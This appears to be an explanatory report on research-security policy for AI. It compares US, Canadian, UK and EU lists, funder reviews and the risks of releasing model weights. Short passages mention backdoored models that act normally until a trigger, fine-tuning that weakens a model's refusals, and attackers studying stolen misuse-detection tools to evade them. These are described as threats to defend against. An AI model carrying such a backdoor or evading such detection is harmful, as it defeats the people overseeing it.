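# Research-security controls on sharing and reusing AI models, datasets and code

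## What research security is and what it tries to protect in AI research

Research security is the set of rules and practices that governments, funders and universities use to try to protect publicly funded research from theft, misuse and covert foreign influence. The rules cover who joins a project, what those people must disclose about their other employers and funders, and what may leave the laboratory, to whom and in what form. They predate modern AI and don't fit it well, because AI researchers often share the working technology itself, while researchers in most fields publish a description of their work.

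The United States settled its official definition of research security in January 2022, when the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a White House body that coordinates science policy, published its *Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33)* (2022) to help federal agencies carry out a 2021 presidential memorandum. This definition covers the misappropriation of research to the detriment of national or economic security, related breaches of research integrity, and interference by foreign governments. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security* (2024) uses a wider definition. Like the US definition, it covers the risk that critical knowledge will reach foreign armies and intelligence services, but it also includes foreign pressure that leads scholars to censor themselves and the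 use of European technology to suppress fundamental rights. Under the EU definition, a face-recognition model that a foreign police force uses against dissidents is a research security problem even if no army benefits from it.

Research integrity is closely related to research security. The NSTC defines integrity as honest and verifiable methods, accurate reporting and respect for professional codes. Someone who invents a benchmark score breaches integrity even if no foreign state is involved, while a professor who hides a second salary from a foreign university may breach both integrity and security. The two can conflict in practice, because integrity favours releasing code and data so that others can check a result, while security may favour withholding them. Canada's chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, however, says in the Government of Canada's *Why safeguard your research?* that integrity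 and security are not at odds.

Cybersecurity is only one part of research security. *Guidelines for Research Security Programs at Covered Institutions* (Prabhakar, 2024) lists four elements that the largest recipients of federal research money must have in place: cybersecurity, foreign travel security, research security training and export control training. Cybersecurity is not enough because much loss happens without a break-in. For example, a firewall does not stop a visiting researcher with a valid account from taking material. The Council of the European Union holds that outsiders sometimes steal or deceive, but more often exploit academic cooperation that looks genuine, though it gives no numbers, which would be hard to get. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding, based on asking experts how rivals might obtain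 AI companies' techniques. Many of the 44 routes it identifies involve people, and the experts rated human spying and staff lapses as highly feasible for attackers at every level.

Finally, AI safety concerns the harm an AI system may do through misuse or its own faults, whoever holds it, whereas research security depends on who holds it. A model that designs better radar antennas may be safe and still be something a defence ministry wants to keep from rivals. The two concerns can overlap. According to ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations*, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, warned that attackers could steal tools built to detect misuse of AI and study them to find ways around detection.

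### How the concern arose

The American policy that still governs open research grew out of Cold War fears that the Soviet bloc was building up its armed forces with leaked American technology. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of university research, sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of whether scientific information needed controls. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel, which concluded that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

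President Reagan's administration took up that finding in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as opposed to proprietary work and to industrial development and production. It says the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the funding agency must use classification, and must decide whether to classify the work before making the award. The agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

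That exception has since allowed many controls, because Congress can pass laws that reach unclassified research. Export control is the main example, though its rules exempt most work meant for publication through the fundamental research exclusion. The directive also acknowledged that universities had been a minor source of leaks, but said a more significant problem might well develop as universities, government and industry worked more closely together.

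In January 2021, in the last week of his first term, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) to protect government-supported research against foreign interference and exploitation. The memorandum repeats the case for openness and cites the 1985 definition with approval. It then charges that some governments, naming China's, do not reciprocate this openness and use other countries' research to avoid the cost and risk of doing their own. That passage gives no figures for what the United States had lost.

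NSPM-33 shifted the main focus of control from a project's results, which NSDD-189 covers, to the people working on it. Researchers must disclose their other posts, their outside funding and any part in a foreign government's talent recruitment programme, and consular officers may look into a visa applicant's research history. None of this stops anyone from publishing. President Biden's administration kept the policy, and Prabhakar, then the president's science adviser, wrote that officials now recognised risks in many activities that researchers "were encouraged to undertake only a decade ago", including collaborations with China.

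NSDD-189 is still in force in 2026, but a legal overview on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, describes its premise as under pressure. The clearest sign is a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025 that would bar federal money for fundamental research that universities do with certain foreign institutions, including any Chinese university that supports national defence. Under the bill, restrictions would depend on who researchers work with as well as on whether they would publish the work, which was the 1985 test.

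In Canada, too, fears that foreign entities were exploiting the openness of universities led the government and universities to form a joint working group in 2018, according to the U15's *Safeguarding Research in Canada* (2023). *Trusted Research Guidance for Academics*, from the NPSA, the British government's protective security agency, says that Britain's Trusted Research campaign began in September 2019 at the annual conference of the universities' national association.

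AI became more prominent in British discussion of research security in April 2025, when a Turing Institute report called the country's AI research a particularly high-priority target for hostile states. *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025), a notice from Cardiff University, which employs some of the report's co-authors, adds that awareness of the risks varied across universities and that researchers had strong incentives to publish but little incentive to follow existing guidance.

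### What an AI project produces

"Sharing a model" can mean several different things, and what a recipient can do depends on which of them changes hands.

| Output | What it is | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | A written account of the method and results | Learn the idea and try to rebuild it, given data, computing power and skill |
| Code | The programs that prepare data and train or run the model | Repeat or adapt the training, but not skip it |
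| Training data | The text, images or records from which the model learns | Train other models, or study the people and places in the records |
| Weights | The learned numbers that training produces | Run the model on private machines and change it |
| Fine-tuned version | Weights after further training on a narrower set of data | The same, with the specialist skill already in place |
| Hosted access | Use of a model that stays on its owner's servers | Send questions and collect answers until the owner closes the account |

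Know-how is valuable, but it is missing from the table because nobody hands it over as a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. Such methods are held in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and they leak through conversation. The study lists conference presentations among the leaks. It is about companies that want to keep their techniques secret, and its main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it. That suits universities badly, because presenting work at conferences is a central part of an academic's job.

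Sharing a model's weights gives others much more than a paper describing the model does, and most of the hard questions about AI and research security start from this difference. Suppose a group trains a model to identify military vehicles in satellite images. A rival laboratory that has only the paper must still gather and label images, write the missing code and pay for the training, which takes months. If it has the weights, it can start finding vehicles the same afternoon.

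RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, compared what it takes to rebuild a leading model with what it takes to use a stolen one. Rebuilding a model from nothing requires data, algorithmic skill and a vast amount of computing. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using stolen weights requires only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and enough computing power to run it. A thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of running the model at the time at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Both models and the prices are long out of date, but making a model still costs far more than running it.

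Copying a model costs almost nothing. University models may be even more exposed than leading ones because they are smaller. RAND estimated that the weights of leading models took up terabytes, and considered this an advantage for defenders because such a large transfer is easier to notice. But a model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

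Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them. Further training on a modest number of new examples can specialize a general model or make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The original developers have no control over this and usually do not know it has happened.

Developers also cannot take back a model's weights once others have downloaded them. A paper cannot be recalled either, but its readers still have to do the work themselves, while a downloaded model keeps working on every machine that has a copy, whatever its developers later discover about it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. It also concluded that guarding any particular copy is pointless once the developer has released the model to the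 public.

Not every model is worth guarding. RAND's study excluded models whose weights nobody has reason to consider critical, and that surely describes a large share of university models. Critical weights are hard to protect, even for the richest developers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five levels of protection, too low to stop a highly capable state. University laboratories have far smaller security budgets.

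### Four acts that the rules treat differently

Within a few months, researchers on a single project can download an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), fine-tune it on patient records that stay on a hospital's servers, send the fine-tuned model to a co-author abroad, and post everything when the paper appears. Different rules apply at each step because they are meant to prevent different harms.

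**Open publication.** The main fear is military use. A foreign army's engineers can download a public model as easily as a student can, and the researchers who released it will never know. Theft is hardly a concern because the work is already freely available. Although publishing is the broadest form of sharing, American law mostly leaves published research alone, in keeping with the 1985 policy.

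**Sharing with a named partner.** The concern is theft in a broad sense, where the partner passes the material to someone else or exploits it first. The sender can at least look into the partner beforehand and ask for a signed agreement, but may also face stricter legal requirements than someone who publishes. Stony Brook University's *Sharing Research Information*, a guide for its staff, warns researchers not to treat information as public merely because they plan to publish it or have shown it to a few people. So a scientist who emails unpublished code to a colleague abroad may need an export review first, but may not need one once the same code is openly available. The guide adds that most international collaborations go ahead without restriction.

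Stony Brook University also counts giving remote access as sharing, even though no file changes hands. With datasets, the fear is that access will expose the people in them. The NPSA's *Trusted Research Guidance for Senior Leaders* lists personal data, along with research data and intellectual property, among the things that hostile states seek from universities. Some datasets are sensitive for other reasons. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers* reports the Turing Institute's warning that the data behind a model could offer insights that affect defence planning. With hosted models, the danger is that a user will collect enough answers to train a copy. In both cases the owner can still watch what users do and cut them off, which is not possible after publication.

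When researchers reuse other people's models, datasets or code, the main concern is tampering. Someone may have altered a dataset, or trained a model to behave normally until it meets a particular trigger, which is called a backdoor. Research security policy has mostly dealt with outgoing material, but Brandon University's *Safeguarding Your Research*, a Canadian guide, lists research inputs among the things to protect, and in 2022 the NSTC told research organisations to scan files from outside as they download them. Such scans look for malicious code, which a backdoor in a model's weights does not contain, because it is a pattern in billions of numbers that otherwise work as they should. American funders have begun to pay for work on the problem. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях*, reports that the NSF granted Indiana University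 $1.18 million to look for vulnerabilities in open models that scientists now use widely.

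## Lists of sensitive technologies, institutions and countries

Whether a research security rule applies to any of those four acts often depends on whether the project counts as sensitive, which governments mostly decide using lists. Technology lists cover fields of research, partner lists cover universities and laboratories, and country lists cover states. Governments combine these lists differently, so the same AI project can lose its funding in one system and not be flagged in another.

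### Canada's two lists

Under Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023), federal funders refuse a university's grant application if the research would advance a listed sensitive technology and anyone working on it has a current tie to a listed institution. A tie means a job or appointment at the institution, research conducted there, or funding or in-kind support from it. The policy does not restrict AI research with other partners. Since 1 May 2024, it has applied to the three federal granting councils and the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for research facilities.

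Public Safety Canada, the national security ministry, drew up the technology list with scientists from across the government. It chose fields that matter to Canadian research and that foreign states or other groups might try to take. The Government of Canada's *Sensitive Technology Research Areas* has eleven categories, one of them for AI and big data. The entry defines AI as the science of getting computers to imitate human behaviour or intelligence with the help of data and algorithms. Only its six sub-categories count:

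- AI chips
- computer vision
- data science and big data
- digital twins (virtual copies of physical objects that predict how the real ones will behave)
- machine learning
- natural language processing

The machine learning entry covers programs that learn from data to make better decisions about new data, and gives neural networks as an example. That describes nearly every AI system built today. The entry has no threshold for a model's size, computing power or military value.

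The breadth of the list matters less than it might because the policy covers only research that advances a listed technology, not research that merely uses one. A grant advances a technology if it aims to produce knowledge that contributes to the technology's development. The Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives a social scientist who sorts data with AI as an example of mere use. If that scientist makes an advance in AI, they must tell the funder and wait for approval before starting the new line of work. Applicants first judge whether their own research advances a listed technology, and officials advise them to err on the side of caution.

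Canada's partner list names organisations that the government thinks pose the highest risk because of direct or indirect links to foreign armed forces, defence or state security. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024) has 103 entries: 85 in China, 12 in Iran and six in Russia. Many are plainly military, such as the Rocket Force Command College. Others, such as Tianjin University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, are large universities that also do civilian research. The department gives no reasons for individual entries.

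Everyone with a named role in an application that advances a listed technology must attest that they have no tie to a listed organisation. Named roles normally include applicants, co-applicants and collaborators, though Canada's health research council exempts collaborators. Students and staff without a named role don't have to sign an attestation, but they must also have no such ties while the grant lasts. Anyone with a tie can end it or leave the project; otherwise the application fails. Past ties don't count, so a graduate of a listed university can join a Canadian AI laboratory if they have no remaining obligation to return.

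Canada's policy counts software, technologies and databases as in-kind support, so a Canadian who trains a model on a private dataset from a listed university may have acquired a tie to that university. The policy doesn't settle whether the same applies to a model that the university has posted for anyone to download. Publication is an activity under the grant, so adding a co-author from a listed institution can breach the policy. The Government of Canada makes exceptions for co-authors who did their part of the work before joining the listed institution, and for large consortia that name every member as an author.

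Canada has a second technology list, which the Government of Canada (2025) published for uses such as foreign investment reviews and export controls. According to the University of Victoria, a technology belongs on this list if its transfer could injure Canada's security by strengthening an adversary's military or intelligence services, or by weakening those of Canada or its allies. The two lists share their main headings, but grant applicants still use the older one.

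### The Pentagon's list of institutions

The United States has a partner list that works without any technology test. Congress ordered it in Section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, one of the yearly laws that set Pentagon policy, and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, compiles it. As later amended, the law covers academic institutions in China, Russia and other countries on any of these grounds:

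- a history of improper technology transfer, intellectual property theft or espionage
- direction by a military or intelligence service
- recruiting foreigners to pass on knowledge for military or intelligence purposes, or concealing links to defence or intelligence agencies
- a serious risk of improper transfer of unpublished data, technology or research

A strong civilian university could meet the last ground without having done anything wrong, because that ground concerns what might happen. Yet the department describes the listed entities as confirmed to be engaging in activities that threaten US national security.

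The latest edition, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, came out on 23 July 2026 despite its title. It names 130 institutions: 88 in China, 33 in Russia and nine in Iran. The University of Illinois counts more than 25 additions. They include Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Frontado (2026) reports in *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities* that the restrictions now extend beyond institutions linked to the military. The Department's lists also name six foreign talent recruitment programmes, including the Thousand Talents Plan, and cover any other programme that meets the criteria in a 2022 law.

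Some of the list's inclusions and omissions are odd. Peking University and Zhejiang University are missing, and the only part of Tsinghua University listed is a centre for security and strategy. The entry for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a vast network of institutes, includes the phrase "and select affiliates" and names ten. An American who works with an institute that isn't named would need a lawyer's opinion on whether listing the academy also covers that institute.

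The Pentagon normally cannot fund university research done in collaboration with a listed institution. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) traces the ban to the 2025 defence act, which barred grants and contracts to universities "for the specific purposes of conducting fundamental research in collaboration with" such an institution or anyone it employs. The following year's act extended the ban to fiscal 2026 funds. A senior official can waive it case by case if national security interests justify doing so. The 1985 directive on fundamental research allowed for statutes of this kind.

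The department words the ban more broadly than Congress did. Its introduction to the list says that, from fiscal 2026, no funds may go to fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed entity, including use of the entity's equipment. If a Fudan co-author joined an AI project halfway through, the American university could argue under the statute that the Pentagon never made the award for the purpose of that collaboration, but it would be unwise to count on this argument. Even where the ban does not apply, a tie to a listed institution weighs against a proposal in the matrix Pentagon officials use to review applications.

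Congressional negotiators dropped a stricter proposal that would have stopped the leaders of defence research projects from working with foreign entities of concern for three years, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. The NSF also announced in July 2026 that its money could not support research in collaboration with organisations on certain government restricted-party lists, according to Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026). Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* puts the number of lists at 12. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would apply a similar ban to all federal research awards.

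Allies with similar concerns list different institutions. Moscow State University and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology are on the Pentagon's list but not in Canada's January 2024 edition, which includes no large Russian teaching university. Canada lists Hunan University and Iran's Shahid Beheshti University, which are not on the Pentagon's list. A laboratory with partners in both the United States and Canada has to check both lists.

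### Naming countries or staying neutral

A country test is the bluntest of the three. Legislators usually list the countries in a statute, which may let an official add more. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries of concern and lets the secretary of state add others. Researchers can't work on federally funded research projects if they belong to a "malign" talent recruitment programme, a category that depends partly on sponsorship from such a country. The US rule on bulk personal data has its own list of six countries.

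Canada calls its policy "country-agnostic", meaning that the rules don't single out any state. The official reasons are that threats can come from anywhere and that the policy should not profile any people or country. Internal documents described in FIPA's *Ottawa worried about chill in ethnic communities over research security* show that officials had further reasons, as they feared a chill within ethnic communities and damage to Canada's relations with other states. The Council of the European Union also recommends a country-agnostic approach, and Britain's investment-screening law applies to buyers of every nationality, including British buyers.

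Canada's policy names 103 organisations, all in the same three countries as the 130 on the Pentagon's list, so its neutrality is open to question. But because it lists organisations rather than banning whole countries, a researcher at an unlisted Chinese university can still join a Canadian machine learning grant. The policy also does not consider nationality. The Government of Canada says that excluding people from a project because of their ethnicity or country of origin is discriminatory and does not improve security.

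Canada's country-neutral policy worked badly before the government published any names. The Logic's *Feds won't name countries targeted in research security crackdown* reported that when ministers announced the tougher line in February 2023, their statement listed no countries or sensitive fields and didn't explain what made an institution "connected to" a foreign military. The responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told reporters that the restrictions covered "China and others". Researchers had to guess what else was covered until the lists came out eleven months later, in January 2024.

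An institution can't escape a country-based rule by changing its name. Canada's list of institutions, by contrast, needs 30 aliases for a single entry, the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons. But a country-based rule applies equally to that academy and a provincial crop institute. For open research, naming institutions seems better, provided that somebody keeps the names current. Neither Canada nor the Pentagon publishes the evidence behind individual entries, so outsiders can't tell how well the lists identify the real risks.

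### Four governments' definitions of sensitive AI

Canada's AI entry is broad, as are most of the others. In the United States, the NSTC's critical and emerging technologies list of February 2024 includes machine learning, deep learning, foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks), generative systems, and perception and recognition. It also covers techniques for making AI safe and trustworthy. The NSTC offered the list as a reference for agencies, so matching an entry has no automatic effect on a research project.

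The European Commission's recommendation of October 2023 lists ten critical technology areas and puts AI among the four it considered most urgent. The Commission chose the areas based on how transformative a technology is, whether civilian work on it could feed military programmes, and whether people could use it to violate human rights. The AI entry covers high-performance computing, cloud and edge computing, data analytics, computer vision, language processing and object recognition. The Commission asked member states to jointly assess the risks in these areas, but placed no duty on individual researchers.

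Britain defines AI in 2021 regulations under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers review and block takeovers. The regulations define AI broadly, as technology that lets software perceive, interpret data and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, but they cover only work for three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. A buyer who wants more than a quarter of a company doing such work in Britain must notify the government first. The Act also applies to universities, because ministers can review sales and licences of technology. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

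### Two projects, different verdicts

One university project might develop a new method for training large language models, while another might use an existing vision model to spot disease in photographs of crops.

| List | New training method | Crop-disease detection | Effect of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's research list | Match: advances machine learning | No match: uses existing technology | Team members attest; a tie to a named organisation blocks the grant |
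| US critical-technology list | Match | Match on the wording | None automatic |
| EU list of 2023 | Match, through language processing | Match, through computer vision | None automatic; states assess the field's risks |
| UK investment definition | Probably no match: none of the three purposes | Probable match: identifies objects | Buyer of a large enough stake in a company must notify |
| Section 1286 list | Topic irrelevant | Topic irrelevant | A listed partner blocks Pentagon funds |
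| Country lists | Topic usually irrelevant | Topic usually irrelevant | Depends on the statute |

The British test gives the opposite result to the Canadian one because it depends on particular uses rather than new knowledge. A general training method could improve thousands of later systems, but it is outside the British regulations because it has none of the purposes they list. Software that finds blight on potato leaves meets the British test because identifying objects is a listed purpose.

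If both projects had a partner at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on both partner lists, Canada would refuse to fund the training method but could fund the crop work. The Pentagon could fund neither without a waiver. If the partner were at Shanghai Jiao Tong instead, both projects would pass under Canada's January 2024 list, but the Pentagon would still need a waiver to fund either. If the researchers worked alone and posted their weights online, neither partner rule would apply, and anyone, including engineers in Harbin, could download the model.

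The crop project could also change category unintentionally. Labelled pictures of rare diseases are scarce, so the team might invent a way to train the model on fewer of them. That would be an advance in machine learning, which AI conferences reward. In Canada, the team would then have to tell its funder, collect attestations and hold back the new work until the funder agreed.

### Whether "AI" is too wide a category

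This supports the main objection to technology lists, that "AI" is too broad a category to separate dangerous research from harmless research. Computer vision, for example, includes better ways to read tumour scans and to guide missiles. Canada's distinction between advancing a technology and using it excludes many harmless projects, but it sorts research by whether it develops methods or applies them, which doesn't determine how risky it is. Fine-tuning an existing model to find military vehicles in satellite images could count as mere use under the AI entry, although Canada's separate categories for weapons and surveillance might catch it. A theoretical paper on why neural networks generalise would count as an advance.

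The usual reply, which has some merit, is that even a crude list tells researchers where they stand before they apply. Universities Canada welcomed the "clarity" of the January 2024 announcement, Global News reported. The University of British Columbia's *2025 Research Security Conference Final Report* (2025) calls the policy and its companion guidelines a useful framework, but adds that smaller institutions lack the money to deal fully with new problems. Both comments concern the whole arrangement, and much of its clarity comes from the named institutions, since it is easier to look up a university than to decide whether a project "advances" machine learning.

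Even a list of names gives less certainty when the names change. Officials in Canada check an attestation against the list as it stood when the researcher applied. The American ban follows the most recent list, so a partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong that was acceptable in June 2026 became a funding problem in July. The University of Kentucky also warned its staff that the NSF had not yet defined "collaboration" for its plan and that co-authorship might count. Universities respond cautiously. After the Pentagon ordered 30 of them in August 2026 to audit their foreign ties, some also ended relationships with organisations that were not on the list, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026).

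A narrower AI entry would help but would be hard to write. Limits based on model size or computing power go out of date quickly, and limits based on purpose can miss general methods, as the British definition does. The broad entry does little damage in Canada, where a technology match alone adds only a few forms and applicants lose the grant only if a named institution is also involved. It would be much harder to defend in a system that refused funding because of a technology match alone.

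## How funders review proposals and set conditions on awards

Security staff at the Pentagon and the NSF check applicants against the lists after scientific reviewers have picked the proposals worth funding. Pentagon reviewers use a table of ties that either block an award or call for precautions. NSF staff follow a looser process and can also consider what the research might be used for. Neither review includes a standard question about whether the team will post its model, data or code online.

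### What applicants disclose and who checks it

The review starts with what applicants report about themselves. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* lists the main items that the NSF checks: professional posts, other research funding, in-kind support, international collaborations and any participation in a talent recruitment programme sponsored by a foreign government. The agency also checks that researchers have completed their security training and filed their yearly certifications.

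The Pentagon's checks cover people the university designates as essential to the project, usually the principal investigator and other senior staff. In AI, the person who trains the model and controls the code repository is often a graduate student. If the university doesn't designate that student, the Pentagon doesn't check them, even though they may be the team member best able to send the model's weights abroad.

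Reviewers also look beyond the forms. The Department of War (2026) considers signs of foreign funding or foreign posts in CVs, publications, university web announcements and social media. A pattern of failing to disclose these raises further concern, so if an applicant repeatedly omits honorary titles, both the titles and the omissions can count against them.

### The Pentagon's decision matrix

The Pentagon updated its decision matrix for 2026, following a January memorandum on research security. Officials apply this table to fundamental research proposals that they have already selected for a possible award. It has four factors, and past conduct counts for five years.

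| Factor | Funding prohibited | Mitigation required | No mitigation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent programmes | Applicant now takes part in a malign programme | Signs that the applicant took part in one, or a journal co-author who is a participant | No sign that the applicant took part |
| Funding sources | Nothing | Signs of money from a country or entity of concern | No such signs |
| Patents | Nothing | US-funded invention patented first in a country of concern, or first in another foreign country without disclosure; a joint patent with someone at a listed organisation | US-funded inventions patented first in the United States; no joint patents with listed organisations |
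| Listed organisations | Proposed research with a listed organisation or its employees, or funding that would go to either | Signs of an affiliation, or a journal co-author who is at a listed organisation when the review takes place | No such signs |

A talent programme counts as malign if it meets two tests. It must offer a reward, such as cash, travel, research money or a title, in return for any of nine things, which include recruiting other researchers, hiding the arrangement and handing over unpublished material without permission. It must also have a sponsor in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or appear on the Pentagon's lists. The unpublished material can include "data products", which probably covers model weights, but this matters only if someone hands over the weights in return for such a reward.

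**Funding sources.** Past funding from the Chinese government does not by itself disqualify anyone. But the definition of a foreign entity of concern includes anything "subject to the jurisdiction" of a hostile government, which seems to cover every company based in China. An AI laboratory that accepted a gift from a Chinese technology company in 2023 would therefore need mitigation.

The patent factor is the only one in the matrix that concerns a product of the research. It suits chemistry or electronics better than AI, where groups often share their work by posting it. The matrix calls for mitigation when a team patents a federally funded training method in China before patenting it in the United States. It has no entry for a team that uploads the trained model to a Chinese hosting site.

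**Listed organisations.** Congress banned collaboration with institutions on the Section 1286 list, and the Pentagon has extended the ban to 12 more lists. They include the Commerce Department's Entity List of organisations that face export restrictions, the Treasury's sanctions list, and lists of Chinese military, telecommunications and chip companies. The ban also covers equipment, but the matrix doesn't define the term. Downloading an open-weight model from a listed company probably isn't covered, but renting time on that company's servers might be.

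Co-authorship alone can lead to mitigation but should not lead to rejection. The matrix mentions only co-authors in scientific and engineering journals, but AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. A reviewer who reads the matrix literally could ignore conference papers, though I doubt many applicants would want to rely on that.

The matrix doesn't list the measures that count as mitigation. Programme officials decide case by case, so two offices could ask for different measures from applicants with identical records.

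### An invented applicant

Suppose that in December 2026 the Pentagon is reviewing a proposal from Dr Hale, a fictional computer scientist at an American university. She wants to train a vision model that helps small drones navigate without satellite signals. She plans to post the weights, code and training images when she publishes the paper.

Neither Hale nor any of her co-authors has joined a talent programme. A Chinese government agency paid for some of her work until early 2020, which is too long ago to count. She has one patent from federally funded research, and she filed it in the United States first. However, she has ties to two listed organisations, either of which requires mitigation. She held an honorary post at the Harbin Institute of Technology until 2023, and a co-author on one of her journal articles now works at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

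Hale can still get her grant. Officials might have her confirm in writing that the Harbin post has ended and report any new contact with listed institutions. If she had named the co-author as a partner in the new project, the Pentagon would have had to reject her proposal unless an assistant secretary granted a waiver. But if she leaves the co-author out and releases everything as planned, the co-author can download the weights the same day, and under the matrix, this would not count against her.

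This is odd because the department's own definition of research security risk includes the chance that someone will misappropriate a project's results. The matrix measures that chance almost entirely through the applicants' connections.

### The National Science Foundation's TRUST process

The NSF's process comes closer to examining the research. *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (NSF, 2024) sets out a decision tree with three branches. Security analysts look first for worrying appointments and funding, and then for anything the applicants failed to disclose. A team of five or six programme staff, security staff and subject experts then considers whether the research could have foreseeable national security applications, a step Congress required. If the team finds enough risk, the NSF and the university work out how to reduce it.

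*Getting to ‘Yes’* (Zhang, 2024) describes a briefing at which Rebecca Keiser, then the NSF's chief research security official, gave examples of mitigation. The NSF might explain its concerns to the researchers, have them give up money from a doubtful source, or require more frequent reports so that officials notice if the work drifts towards something sensitive. Keiser said the aim was to "get to 'yes'", partly because researchers the agency turns down may look for money elsewhere.

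The NSF began TRUST reviews with quantum proposals in fiscal 2025 and planned to add the other key technology areas in the CHIPS and Science Act, including AI and machine learning, according to Nextgov's *NSF releases new framework for ensuring security in scientific research* (2024). Quantum science is the only field confirmed so far, and the published schedule gives no date for AI. In 2026 the NSF's draft of a new grant guide still described TRUST as a pilot, according to the University of Michigan's *NSF releases request for information*. Under the draft, the NSF could no longer return a proposal unreviewed because of credible security concerns and would send it through TRUST instead. AI applicants can't assume they are exempt, because Stony Brook University tells its staff that TRUST reviewers may look at critical and emerging technologies in general.

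Adding AI would take a lot of work. The NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year, and Keiser said her office was "very nervous" about reviewing all its grants case by case. A list of sensitive topics would be quicker, and Congress had requested one. The NSF advised against it after JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, warned that a list could restrict harmless work and miss less obvious risks. The broad AI entries in other governments' lists lend some support to JASON's warning.

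Kelvin Droegemeier, a former White House science official, warned that applicants would probably word their proposals to avoid the NSF's mitigation process, and that worrying features might then appear only in annual reports, which get less scrutiny. Keiser replied that programme officers had begun to bring concerns to her office, which could usually settle them easily. That helps if the officer recognises the concern, but some changes to AI projects might not look like security matters. For example, a team can decide halfway through a grant to train a much larger model, or to release weights it had meant to keep private.

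### Canada, Britain and the European Union

In 2021, the Canadian government introduced the National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships, which cover work with companies and complement its policy on listed technologies and institutions. University applicants with a private-sector partner fill in a risk assessment form about the research and the partner, and propose ways to reduce any risks. The funder can refer difficult cases to the national security agencies and can refuse the grant if the risks remain too high. The guidelines also encourage applicants to agree with the partner on how it will use the findings, which can include a model, but such an agreement covers only that partner's use.

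UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, leaves most of the judgement to universities. Under its Trusted Research and Innovation principles, also from 2021, it expects grant holders to assess their partners and manage the information they share with them. A university could apply these principles to a planned model release, but only on its own initiative.

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, controls participation by country. Its 2021 regulation lets the Commission limit sensitive projects to organisations in member states, or in those states and selected associated countries. The programme's rules for 2023 and 2024 barred organisations based in China from innovation actions, the projects closest to the market. Applicants must also state whether anyone could misuse their results, which is the closest any of these funders comes to routinely asking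 about outputs.

The European Commission can also object when a grant holder wants to transfer ownership of results, or license them exclusively, to an organisation in a country outside the programme. This power does not cover the public release of a model under an open-weight licence, even though the release makes the model available to every foreign company, because such licences are not exclusive.

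| Funder | What the security review covers | Planned release of models, data or code |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Ties, funding, patents and listed partners | Not a factor |
| NSF, under TRUST | Ties, omissions and possible security applications | May come up; no set question |
| Canada, for company partnerships | Research field and partner | Partner's use of findings, but not public release |
| UKRI | Universities' own checks on partners and sharing | Left to the university |
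| Horizon Europe | Participants' countries and possible misuse | Covered only if applicants report possible misuse |

### Security reviews and open-data rules

The same funders want researchers to share their results. Since 2011, the NSF has required each proposal to include a data management plan describing the data and software the applicants will produce and how they will share them. Its draft guide would also require immediate open access to publications, according to the headline of R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access*. Under Horizon Europe's rules, research data should be as open as possible and as closed as necessary, which lets a grant holder withhold some data for security reasons.

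An AI proposal may therefore already list what the team will release, in a sharing plan written for scientific reviewers. The NSF's published account of TRUST refers to proposal data in general but doesn't mention the plan, and the Pentagon's matrix doesn't refer to sharing plans. One part of a funder can encourage a release while another looks for foreign co-authors.

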